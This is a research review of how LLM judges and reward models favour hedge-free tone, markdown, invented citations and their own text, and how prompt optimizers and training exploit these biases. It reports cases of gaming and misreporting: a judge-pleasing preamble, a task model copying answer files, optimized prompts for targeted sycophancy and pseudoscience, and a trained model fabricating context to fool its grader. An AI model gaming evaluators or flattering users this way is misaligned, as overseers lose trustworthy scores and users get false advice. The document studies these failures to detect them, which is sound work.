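*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges still mark a correct answer as correct when it begins with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". GPT-4o edited 2,000 answers to factual questions to include the expressions of certainty or doubt that language models produce most often, and people checked the results. Five judges then marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

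Plain answers did better than answers with a confident phrase or a hedge. Of 844 correct answers by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% in plain form, 90.1% with a confident phrase and 47.8% with a hedge. The much larger Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8% respectively. Such phrases affected all five judges, including GPT-4o, but affected larger models less. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

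Hedges also made Llama 3 8B stricter with wrong answers. It accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers in plain form and 13% with a hedge. If a prompt made the task model hedge exactly when it was wrong, then at these acceptance rates, with GPT-4's 844 right and 156 wrong answers, the judge would pass about 82% of the outputs. It would pass about 88% of the same answers without the hedges. An optimizer would therefore discard the prompt that warned readers about every mistake. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point.

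A candidate prompt could win under such a judge by telling the task model to "answer directly, without caveats." It doesn't have to tell the model to sound certain, which slightly lowered acceptance in this test.

Tone has less effect on newer judges, at least where they can tell which answer is right. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer in assertive language ("It is definitively established that...") and each right one tentatively ("It is possible that..."). To test the effect of authority, it added invented studies and institutions only to the wrong answers. Further tests on mathematics problems covered formatting and length. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge still chose the correct answer.

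| Judge | Confident tone | Authority | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 | 91.2 | 76.4 |

Invented citations lowered accuracy far more than an assertive tone did. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, did about as well as chance. The paper's main results don't include the same pairs without the alterations, so some of these errors may not be due to the citations. But the confidence test drew on the same set of questions, and Claude got 99% of that test right even though the tone favored the wrong answer. Claude could probably answer most of the questions correctly, so the citations probably caused most of its errors on the authority test.

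When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check its wrong verdicts for bias, it typically recognized that the answer's citation was fabricated and its claim false. It still called the verdict unbiased, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

"Support every claim with a source" is good advice for a task model that has documents to draw on. A model without documents may invent sources, and a judge that can't look them up may reward the invention. These tests used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about claims the judge can't check, like the shop's assurance that a late parcel would arrive shortly. Tone could well matter more for such claims.

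### Formatting

Chat models often write in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. To test whether judges favor it, Soumik showed them 50 pairs, each with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The bias score works as it did for length, and +1 means the judge always picked markdown. Soumik and one other person also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs.

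| Judge | Bias score, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | | | | 57% |

Every judge except Llama had a stronger bias towards markdown than towards length, and Llama leaned only slightly more towards length. Part of the markdown preference may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow, and the preference was weakest in creative writing, where they help least. But the two people preferred markdown much less often than four of the judges did. Two people are a tiny sample, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, but the gap between their 57%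 and Gemini Pro's 97% is too large for sampling error to explain easily.

The results from Yin and colleagues look far more reassuring. In their formatting test, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right solution 97.6% of the time, even though it was in plain text and the wrong one had typeset equations and labelled steps. The two findings are compatible if formatting mostly matters when a judge would otherwise rate two answers about equally.

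A tie-breaker can still decide which prompt survives. Suppose that one candidate prompt produces plain answers that are always right, and another produces markdown answers that are wrong on 10% of inputs. When both answers are right, let the judge have a bias score of +0.68, so that markdown wins 84% of the time. When the markdown answer is wrong, let the judge catch it 97.6% of the time. The win rate of the less accurate prompt is then

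$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.024 \approx 0.76$$

The prompt that produces well-formatted answers would comfortably beat the accurate prompt, and would keep winning until it got about 42% of inputs wrong. The two figures come from different Claude models and different material, so this is only an illustration. It shows that a judge can be very good at spotting well-formatted mistakes and still select a prompt that makes more of them, because most comparisons don't involve a mistake.

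An optimizer can also easily find this trait by chance. An instruction such as "Use headings and numbered steps" changes nearly every output at once and reads like ordinary good advice.

### Searching for traits that nobody suspected

All of these tests measure traits that somebody thought to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a program look for others in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a public ranking at the time. The search resembles prompt optimization, except that its candidates are descriptions of traits:

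1. Several open language models of different sizes answer questions on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads them and proposes traits that the high-scoring ones share.
2. A rewriting model adds each trait to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the answers with and without the trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human opinion, picks the version it prefers.
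4. The program keeps the traits that combine a high reward with a low opinion from Claude, asks for variations on them, and repeats the test.

A trait counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but wins fewer than half of Claude's comparisons. The search found 17 candidates across 20 topics, and 10 of them were statistically significant for both models on new data.

The strangest feature the reward model favored was triple spacing between words. A typo in one sampled answer prompted the proposal "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalized that, and penalized the variation "repeated or doubled words" even more. But the next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward, and the search went on to triple spaces. Claude preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of comparisons at that stage.

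Invented detail is a more practical worry. On questions about plausible events that never happened, adding specific false details to an answer raised its reward by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the embellished answers 15.6% of the time. The reward model's formatting preferences were narrower than those of Soumik's judges. Of seven kinds of formatting, only bold text raised its scores on a broad mixture of prompts, though lists also raised them strongly on requests for how-to guides.

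Differences between reward models and prompted judges affect how far these results carry over. A reward model of this kind produces a score without a rubric or written reasoning, so developers can't change its preferences by rewording instructions. A prompted judge is given criteria each time, and changing them can change what it scores highly. The reward model's scores also have no fixed scale, so 2.52 points can't be compared with a bias score of +0.68.

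The method has a blind spot too. It finds only traits on which the reward model and Claude disagree, so a preference that they share can't appear in the results. The study also covered a single reward model family and used artificial questions. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model trained against the reward model may never learn some of these habits, because it would hardly ever produce such text in the first place. A prompt optimizer has a shorter route to them. One of the 17 candidates was to end with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", which could go into a prompt almost unchanged. (People can also attack judges deliberately, but selection can favour such habits without anyone intending it.)

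### Which preferences are general?

The effect of length varies most between judges, and it also changes with the wording of the judge's instructions. Soumik repeated the length test with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, one of them completeness. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the longer answer rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28, so all five judges now leaned towards the longer answer. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's preference to +0.26, which suggests that the completeness criterion was not the main cause. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a judge can agree with people more often even as its preference for length grows.

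The preference for markdown was steadier. Under that prompt, Claude's score was +0.73 and Gemini Pro's was +0.74, both close to their original scores. Four of the five judges, all except GPT-4o, strongly preferred markdown. Those four came from three companies, and their preference was usually strongest on technical questions.

Invented authority misled all three judges that Yin and colleagues tested, each from a different company, and even the strongest chose the wrong answer about one time in five. Judges from different model families also penalized hedging in 2024, but the penalty was much smaller in the larger models, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never favored tone over a fact it could judge. A developer who knows only that a judge is a recent language model should therefore expect markdown and citations to earn extra points. It is hard to guess whether padding will also earn points without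 testing that judge with the instructions it will use.

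## Do judges favour text like their own, and can a prompt exploit it?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or text like them, above equally good text from elsewhere. The term covers several effects that need separate tests. A judge may overrate its own answers or those of other models in its family, as when one Claude model scores another's work. It may also favour familiar wording, whoever wrote it.

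The distinction matters because one task model writes all the outputs in a prompt search, so a candidate prompt can change their wording but not which model wrote them.

### The founding experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without labels, and picked the better one. In a separate test, it tried to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time after training on 500 examples. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them.

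Swapping the labels that named each summary's author made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary with their own name on it in one collection, but had no clear effect in the other. The study had no independent measure of which summaries were better, but when two models judged the same pairs, their rates of preferring their own work added up to more than 100%, so they can't both have been right every time.

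Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the cause. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The researchers first checked how often each judge agreed with people's votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed on 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. This gap probably overstates GPT-4's bias towards its own answers. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the few votes against it probably include many mistakes and close calls, where even an unbiased judge would often disagree.

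Wataoka and colleagues then compared judges' and people's preferences for answers at different levels of perplexity. Four of six open models favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. At similar perplexity, most of the six treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally, which suggests that they were responding to familiar wording rather than authorship. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available.

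### How much survives a control for quality?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check which answers are correct. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

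Even that 86% may not be favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem may find a wrong solution convincing whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and keeping the opposing answer the same. If $s(x, y)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $x$ over $y$, the excess self-preference is

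$$\Delta = s(\text{own inferior answer}, y) - s(\text{other model's inferior answer}, y)$$

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
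| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The 10.4% figure is a poor guide to any particular judge, because results varied between models. The smallest Qwen model voted for inferior answers half the time, whoever wrote them. GPT-4 was harder on its own inferior summaries than on other models', even though the founding experiments used news summaries. Yet some larger models still showed an excess of 20 points or more. The Qwen 72B figure rests on only 20 answers, but the larger Qwen models showed an excess on several tasks.

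Most of those models date from 2023 and 2024, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They turned coding tests and simple instructions, such as "no commas", into yes-or-no rubric items that a program could check. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

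On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On simple instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate, so its ratio of 20 compares mostly small error rates. On tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's programs failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program as to pass Claude Sonnet's, so subtler mistakes by strong models don't fully explain the effect. Perhaps a model that misreads a problem when it writes the program misreads it again when it judges, which would be a repeated error rather than a preference for its own style.

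The effect is smaller but still noticeable on tasks without a checkable answer. On medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself roughly 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after accounting for its general leniency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places.

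There is less evidence that judges favour other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the two effects separately and found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it found "modest" leniency towards the judge's own family. Pombal and colleagues also report a family effect among Gemma judges on the medical conversations, mainly because those judges overrated the smallest Gemma model. But some Qwen and Llama judges overrated that model by similar amounts, so being in the same family is probably not the main reason for its high scores.

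### Does wording carry the bias?

A prompt can exploit self-preference only to the extent that the judge responds to something the prompt can change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Beyond the Surface*. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of stronger models gave them. Then they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the judge's answers and the competing ones in the same style. With an "attractive" style, bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

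Style may therefore account for part of the effect, but the drop could have another cause. This measure also makes a judge that guesses look biased. A judge choosing at random picks its own answers 50% of the time, which looks like heavy bias if the panel picks them only 30% of the time. Rewriting by a strong model may have improved the weaker answers, raising their win rate with the panel and reducing the apparent bias without changing the judge's preferences. The experiment also made the two sides more alike, and didn't test whether moving text towards the judge's own style raises its score.

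Results from Pombal and colleagues suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, judges still passed their own failed code about 1.5 times as readily as other models'. Few of the judges' own outputs fell in the other quarters, so the comparison there is unreliable. Recognition mattered more for code than for medical conversations. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On medical conversations, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

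### Sharing a model between roles

The biased appeal of a candidate prompt $p$, the $B$ of the earlier model, can be split in a simple way:

$$B(p) = a + g\,F(p)$$

Here $a$ is the bonus for authorship or family, $F(p)$ is how familiar the prompt's outputs look to the judge, and $g$ is the number of points the judge gives for familiarity. This leaves out other biases. Since $a$ is the same for every candidate, selection can act only on $F(p)$. But if the bonus depends on the judge recognising the source, a prompt that disguises the task model's usual style may lose it, so $a$ would vary too.

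How much a prompt can exploit a judge's preference for text like its own depends on whether the judge is also the task model and whether it is also the optimizer model. The predictions below are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody appears to have tested them side by side.

| Judge is also the task model | Judge is also the optimizer model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Outputs look familiar from the start, so style has little room to drift. The judge tends to miss the task model's mistakes, and the optimizer model may miss them too. |
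| Yes | No | The optimizer model may spot those mistakes, but the judge may not reward the fix. A prompt for an unfamiliar house style may lose points. |
| No | Yes | Style has the most room to drift, because the outputs start out less familiar and the optimizer model writes in wording that the judge favours. |
| No | No | Style can drift, but the search has to find the judge's tastes through scores and comments. |

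When the judge is also the task model, the larger danger is probably shared mistakes. Suppose prompt X gives right answers on 80% of inputs and prompt Y on 90%, and the judge passes every right answer. If it also passes 10% of wrong answers, X scores 82% and Y scores 91%. If it passes 60% of wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, X scores 92% and Y scores 96%. A 5-point bonus for style would leave X behind in the first case but put it ahead in the second. The authorship bonus cancels out because both prompts receive it, but leniency towards shared mistakes narrows the gap between a better prompt's score and a worse one's.

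When one model is both judge and optimizer and a different model does the task, the judge's style can reach the task model's output through the prompt. The shop's optimizer model might add a sample reply to show what a good answer looks like, and the task model would then copy its phrasing into hundreds of emails. Panickssery and colleagues argued, but did not test, that an optimizer similar to the reward model could ignore the feedback and optimize directly for the flawed idea of quality they share.

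Using a separate model as the optimizer doesn't rule out exploitation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimizer found a judge's favoured keywords even though nothing in the earlier edits pointed to them, but those keywords may not have reflected the judge's own style. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that the text it scores will be unfamiliar to it, because models often learn from similar data or from each other's outputs. Drift towards the judge's style may improve the replies if the judge writes more clearly than the task model.

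### Does self-preference grow during optimization?

A search found no studies that measured self-preference growing over the rounds of a prompt search. The closest is *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), which studies self-refinement. One model writes an answer, criticizes it, revises it and keeps the revision only if its own feedback rates it higher. The paper reports that this loop amplifies the model's bias towards its own output. But the loop revises single answers and uses one model in every role, so it can't show what happens when the prompt is revised and different models fill the roles.

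A direct test could use two open models of similar strength, A and B, in every combination of judge, task model and optimizer model. The task should have rules that a program can check but leave the wording free, as with the shop's emails. After round $t$, the researchers would pair each output of the surviving prompt with the starting prompt's output for the same input. They would keep only pairs in which both outputs follow the rules or both break the same ones. Both models would then judge those pairs, whichever of them had steered the search. If $w_A(t)$ and $w_B(t)$ are the shares of pairs in which A and B prefer the newer output, the quantity to watch is

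$$G(t) = w_A(t) - w_B(t)$$

Preferences that A and B share equally, perhaps for markdown, cancel out. If the search selects prompts by A's scores and $G$ rises each round, the prompts are coming to appeal specifically to A. To test whether familiarity explains this, the researchers could log the probability each judge assigns to the tokens of every output, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does in its study of family preference. If familiarity is the explanation, the newer outputs should become more predictable to A than to B.

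The test also needs runs in which the surviving prompts are chosen at random. If $G$ rises only when A selects the prompts, selection is exploiting A's preference. If it rises just as much in random runs where A writes the candidates, the style comes from the optimizer model. Replacing the judge would then remove the reward for the drift, but the optimizer would still cause it.

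## When has the judge's score risen without better task performance?

Wahi counts it as a sign of over-optimization when the judge score rises and task performance falls. Performance may also stay flat, and a judge may already overrate the starting prompt before the search begins. If the judge score $S$ and task performance $T$ use the same scale, the starting error can be subtracted:

$$[S(p) - T(p)] - [S(p_0) - T(p_0)]$$

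Here $p_0$ is the starting prompt and $p$ is the one selected by optimization. The result is how much optimization increased the overrating. Few published cases include both measurements, and most of those are either single incidents or experiments with deliberately flawed scores.

### A preamble in the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an earlier paper by Wahi, describes the most direct case, a commercial system that reviews contracts. The paper is based on several months of running prompt optimizers in 2026. For each contract clause, the task model decided whether the clause broke a policy, quoted the offending words and explained the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same as part of their work. A program checked the model's decision against the reviewer's and measured how much their quotations overlapped. A judge decided whether the model's explanation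 matched the reviewer's reasoning.

The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The task model's precision in finding defects (normally the share of flagged problems that are real) did not change. The optimizer may have picked up the terms through a model in the loop that reads failed cases with their verdicts and diagnoses them for the model that writes the edits.

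Wahi calls the gain "entirely lexical camouflage". The content of the edit supports this, since a fixed preamble can't explain what is wrong with a particular clause. The unchanged precision is weaker evidence, because a model could explain defects better without finding them more accurately. The paper also reports no human ratings of the explanations before and after the edit.

The starting score may also have been too low. In another example from the paper, the task model and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The model's reason was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, and the reviewer's was that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If many of the early failures were like this, the preamble helped some sound explanations pass that the judge would have wrongly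 failed, and 80.0% could be closer to the truth than 23.1%. The 57-point rise would still not measure any improvement in the explanations.

The numbers are hard to check because *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives neither the precision figure nor the number of cases behind the two percentages. The test suites in which a judge scored explanations had 9 to 19 cases each, and no set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. For example, three passes in 13 cases make 23.1%, but no number of passes in 13 cases makes 80.0%. The percentages must therefore either combine results from several suites or come from different numbers of cases.

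Each figure also comes from a single run. Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, so chance probably doesn't explain such a large rise. But with so few cases, a modest change in precision would be easy to miss. All the models belonged to one proprietary family, which the paper doesn't name, and a judge from another family might give less weight to the same terms. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the system isn't public.

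The later framework paper cites the same incident with the same percentages, so the two papers count as one observation. Wahi presents the incident there as evidence that a prompt exploited a judge, not as a controlled measurement of how score and performance diverge during a search.

Held-out examples scored by the same judge would probably not have exposed the preamble. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* has this weakness in its best evidence of general improvement. On its largest suite, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and a judge scored both sets.

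### Scores that rose for other reasons

In other incidents in the same system, scores were misleading because the task model copied the expected answers, not because of the judge's preferences. During early runs, the model could open files in its workspace, and some of them contained saved results with those answers. It scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without the files. The same thing happened on five other suites, where the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A faulty test case revealed the copying. Its expected answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, and the runs with file access passed it.

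A data error made another prompt worse at reviewing contracts, even though the prompt agreed better with the labels. A program that turned reviewers' notes into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever it couldn't find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the task model correctly flagged that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge marked the answer wrong because of the bad label, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

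In the third incident, an optimizer was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to a set of reference ratings. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings that the scoring program could read, so the program filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's mixture of 4s and 5s. The optimizer therefore kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

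Even an unbiased judge could have passed the copied answers and applied the bad label, so a gap between score and performance doesn't by itself show that a judge is biased. In the vocabulary case, the wording of the winning edit suggests that the judge's bias raised the score.

### Word Chain and Targeted Sycophancy

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran the prompt optimizer GEPA on three tasks whose scoring had known flaws, to see whether it would write ways to exploit those flaws into its prompts.

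In Word Chain, the task model links words through familiar phrases. For instance, "rock and roll" and "roll the dice" lead from *rock* to *roll* to *dice*. The model must also write a critique of its chain, which a language-model grader reads. If the model describes a phrase as a stretch, the grader may reject that link, so the model can get a higher score by describing every link as sound. Whether a phrase is familiar enough is partly a matter of opinion, so the grader probably has more reason to rely on the model's account than it would on a factual question.

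In the Targeted Sycophancy task, simulated users raise false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow an AI system's advice without question, while others check it with professionals. The reward is higher when the model agrees with the trusting users and corrects the sceptical ones. The task is meant to capture how training on user feedback can teach a model to flatter people.

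The third task consists of multiple-choice questions. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favours following the hint.

Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it openly. In the sycophancy task, one optimized prompt instructed the model to look up how the user had handled advice in the past. The model was to tell sceptics that no scientific evidence supported their suspicions, and to tell believers that credible evidence supported theirs, referring to covert surveillance and quantum mechanics.

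Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the exploitative instructions, which they call prompt sanitization. In general, the reward that GEPA had optimized fell, the reward for what the researchers wanted rose, and exploitation became less frequent. The post gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

The direction of the effect is still informative, because removing the instructions lowered the score and improved the outputs. But in the contract system, precision stayed flat, and no one reported the effect of removing the preamble. Biddulph and Carroll also report that the sanitized prompts kept legitimate gains. The search had both improved the work and exploited the score, so a developer who discarded the whole prompt would have lost those gains.

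These experiments show that a prompt optimizer can find and exploit a flaw in its score. They can't show how often this happens under an ordinary judge, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tasks with exploitable scores. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA sample outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, which suggests that the optimizer had trouble finding some strategies that a prompt could express.

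A model can also use an exploit that its prompt doesn't mention. An earlier version of Word Chain asked the model to examine each phrase with "a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before optimization, the model often wrote no criticism, so it was already avoiding the penalty and GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to do so. Biddulph and Carroll then changed the task to demand as many objections to each phrase as possible, which made the starting model behave honestly enough that GEPA could make it less honest.

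### Which instructions earned the score?

The optimized sycophancy prompt also called for an authoritative tone, bold text at the start of most paragraphs, a set form of greeting and no section headers. Although many judges favour markdown, these style rules don't necessarily show that the search had discovered the judge's preference for bold text.

But Biddulph and Carroll also had an automatic method for cutting whatever didn't contribute to the reward. It removed the surviving prompt's rules about bold text and authoritative style, so the prompt's reward didn't depend on them. The remaining instructions covered how to classify users, what to say to each kind and how to fit the advice to the answer.

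GEPA keeps or discards whole prompts, so if one edit adds a rule that earns points and a rule that does nothing, both survive. A trait in a surviving prompt may therefore have survived only because something else in the prompt earned points. To find out whether the trait contributes to the score, someone has to remove it and score the outputs again.

Let $p_{-j}$ be the surviving prompt without instruction $j$. The two quantities to measure are

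$$\Delta S_j = S(p) - S(p_{-j}), \qquad \Delta T_j = T(p) - T(p_{-j})$$

If $\Delta S_j$ is close to zero, the judge score doesn't depend on that instruction while the others are present. If $\Delta S_j$ is positive, $\Delta T_j$ shows whether the instruction also helps with the task. In our invented example, the shop could run this test on candidate C by removing, one at a time, the three additions that raised its average score to 8.

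| Instruction removed | Judge score | Effect on customers | Likely role of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank the customer | 8.0 | No measurable change | Carried along |
| Use numbered steps | 7.6 | More people write back | Rewarded and useful |
| End with reassurance | 7.3 | Fewer promises that the shop can't keep | Rewarded and harmful |

Three emails would be far too few for this. If the difference between two scores for the same email has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its average over $n$ emails has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is about 0.87 with three emails, which is larger than any difference in the table, and 0.15 with a hundred.

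The shop should also score the full prompt again on the same new emails. Its winning score from the search probably included some luck, so comparing that score with a fresh one for the shortened prompt would make almost any removal look harmful. And the shop should check that removing a rule changed the outputs. Many chat models use bold text without being asked, so they may keep using it after a rule about bold text is deleted.

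Removing one instruction at a time can miss instructions that duplicate each other. One tone rule in the sycophancy prompt recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID". The shortened prompt omits that rule, presumably because the prompt already had another line instructing the model to cite quantum mechanics and surveillance to believers. Yet Biddulph and Carroll found that a prompt with the jargon rule tends to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In a few cases, the model that sanitized the prompts removed the main description of an exploit but left lines like the jargon rule, and some exploitation continued.

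Other leftovers were harder to recognize. Sample replies could demonstrate an exploit that no instruction described. In the multiple-choice task, where some hints took the form of a fake grading script, a line that called the task model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. It is therefore worth removing suspicious instructions together as well as separately, and adding each one to the starting prompt to see its effect alone.

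The test shows only whether an instruction affects the final prompt's score. An instruction may have raised the score in round two and become redundant in round five, when the optimizer added a clearer version. To learn whether it helped an earlier candidate win, the developer would have to remove it from that candidate. A result from one task also doesn't establish what a judge scores highly in general. The sycophancy reward, for example, depended on which users the model agreed with, so bold text may have had little opportunity to affect the score.

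### Self-refinement and training

An optimizer can exploit an evaluator without producing a reusable prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* relates its vocabulary case to a 2024 paper by Pan, He and colleagues, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, which showed that a model can begin to exploit its evaluator by repeatedly revising its work in response to feedback, with no change to its weights. A misleading passage may then affect only one answer. If the passage is in a saved prompt, it can affect every answer produced with that prompt, but a developer can read the prompt and restore an older version.

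A case from the training of a model's weights has better numbers than the prompt studies. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found it by accident while training four models with four different mixtures of rewards each, for 16 runs in all. In one run, Su trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and rewarded those it judged correct. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, and GPT-4o judged those answers too.

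In one of 16 runs, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct began to climb sharply after about 400 training steps, from about 5% to about 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal. In a check of 150 answers at the end of training, 31.3% were judged correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its significant words. The post doesn't explain why the 31.3% is lower than the 95% seen during training.

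Before training, the judged figure was 5.3% and the matched figure was 8.0%. By the formula at the start of this section, training added

$$(31.3 - 6.7) - (5.3 - 8.0) = 27.3$$

percentage points of overrating. GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 answers, and about 40 of those didn't contain the reference. Text matching can miss a correct answer in different words, but it is unlikely to have done so 40 times. The judge wasn't marking at random either. When Su had it grade the same answers five times, the pass rate stayed between 32% and 34%.

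The trained model's answers had become longer, with a distinctive layout of headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers included made-up sections labelled "Key context", compared with at most 13% in any other run. It is surprising that this misled GPT-4o, which had the weakest preference for markdown of the five judges in Soumik's test and was given the correct answer here. A judge with a weak average preference for markdown may still be misled by a particular layout, especially one that comes with invented background.

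Su tested the effect of layout alone by having two language models reformat the answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then judged the answers again. The table shows the percentage it judged correct.

| Model and questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| After training, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
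| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| After training, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The untrained model gained points in every test. The trained model lost points in three of the four, which fits Su's explanation that it had already found a layout close to the one the judge scores highest. Its 10-point gain on SimpleQA after GPT-4o's reformatting fits that explanation less well.

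The untrained model's scores may also have risen because GPT-4o and GPT-5, which know far more facts than Qwen3-4B, corrected some answers while reformatting them. The larger gains with GPT-5 are consistent with this. Su could have tested it by counting how many reformatted answers contained the reference, but the post doesn't report that count. The comparison between judged and matched answers doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that the judge was wrong.

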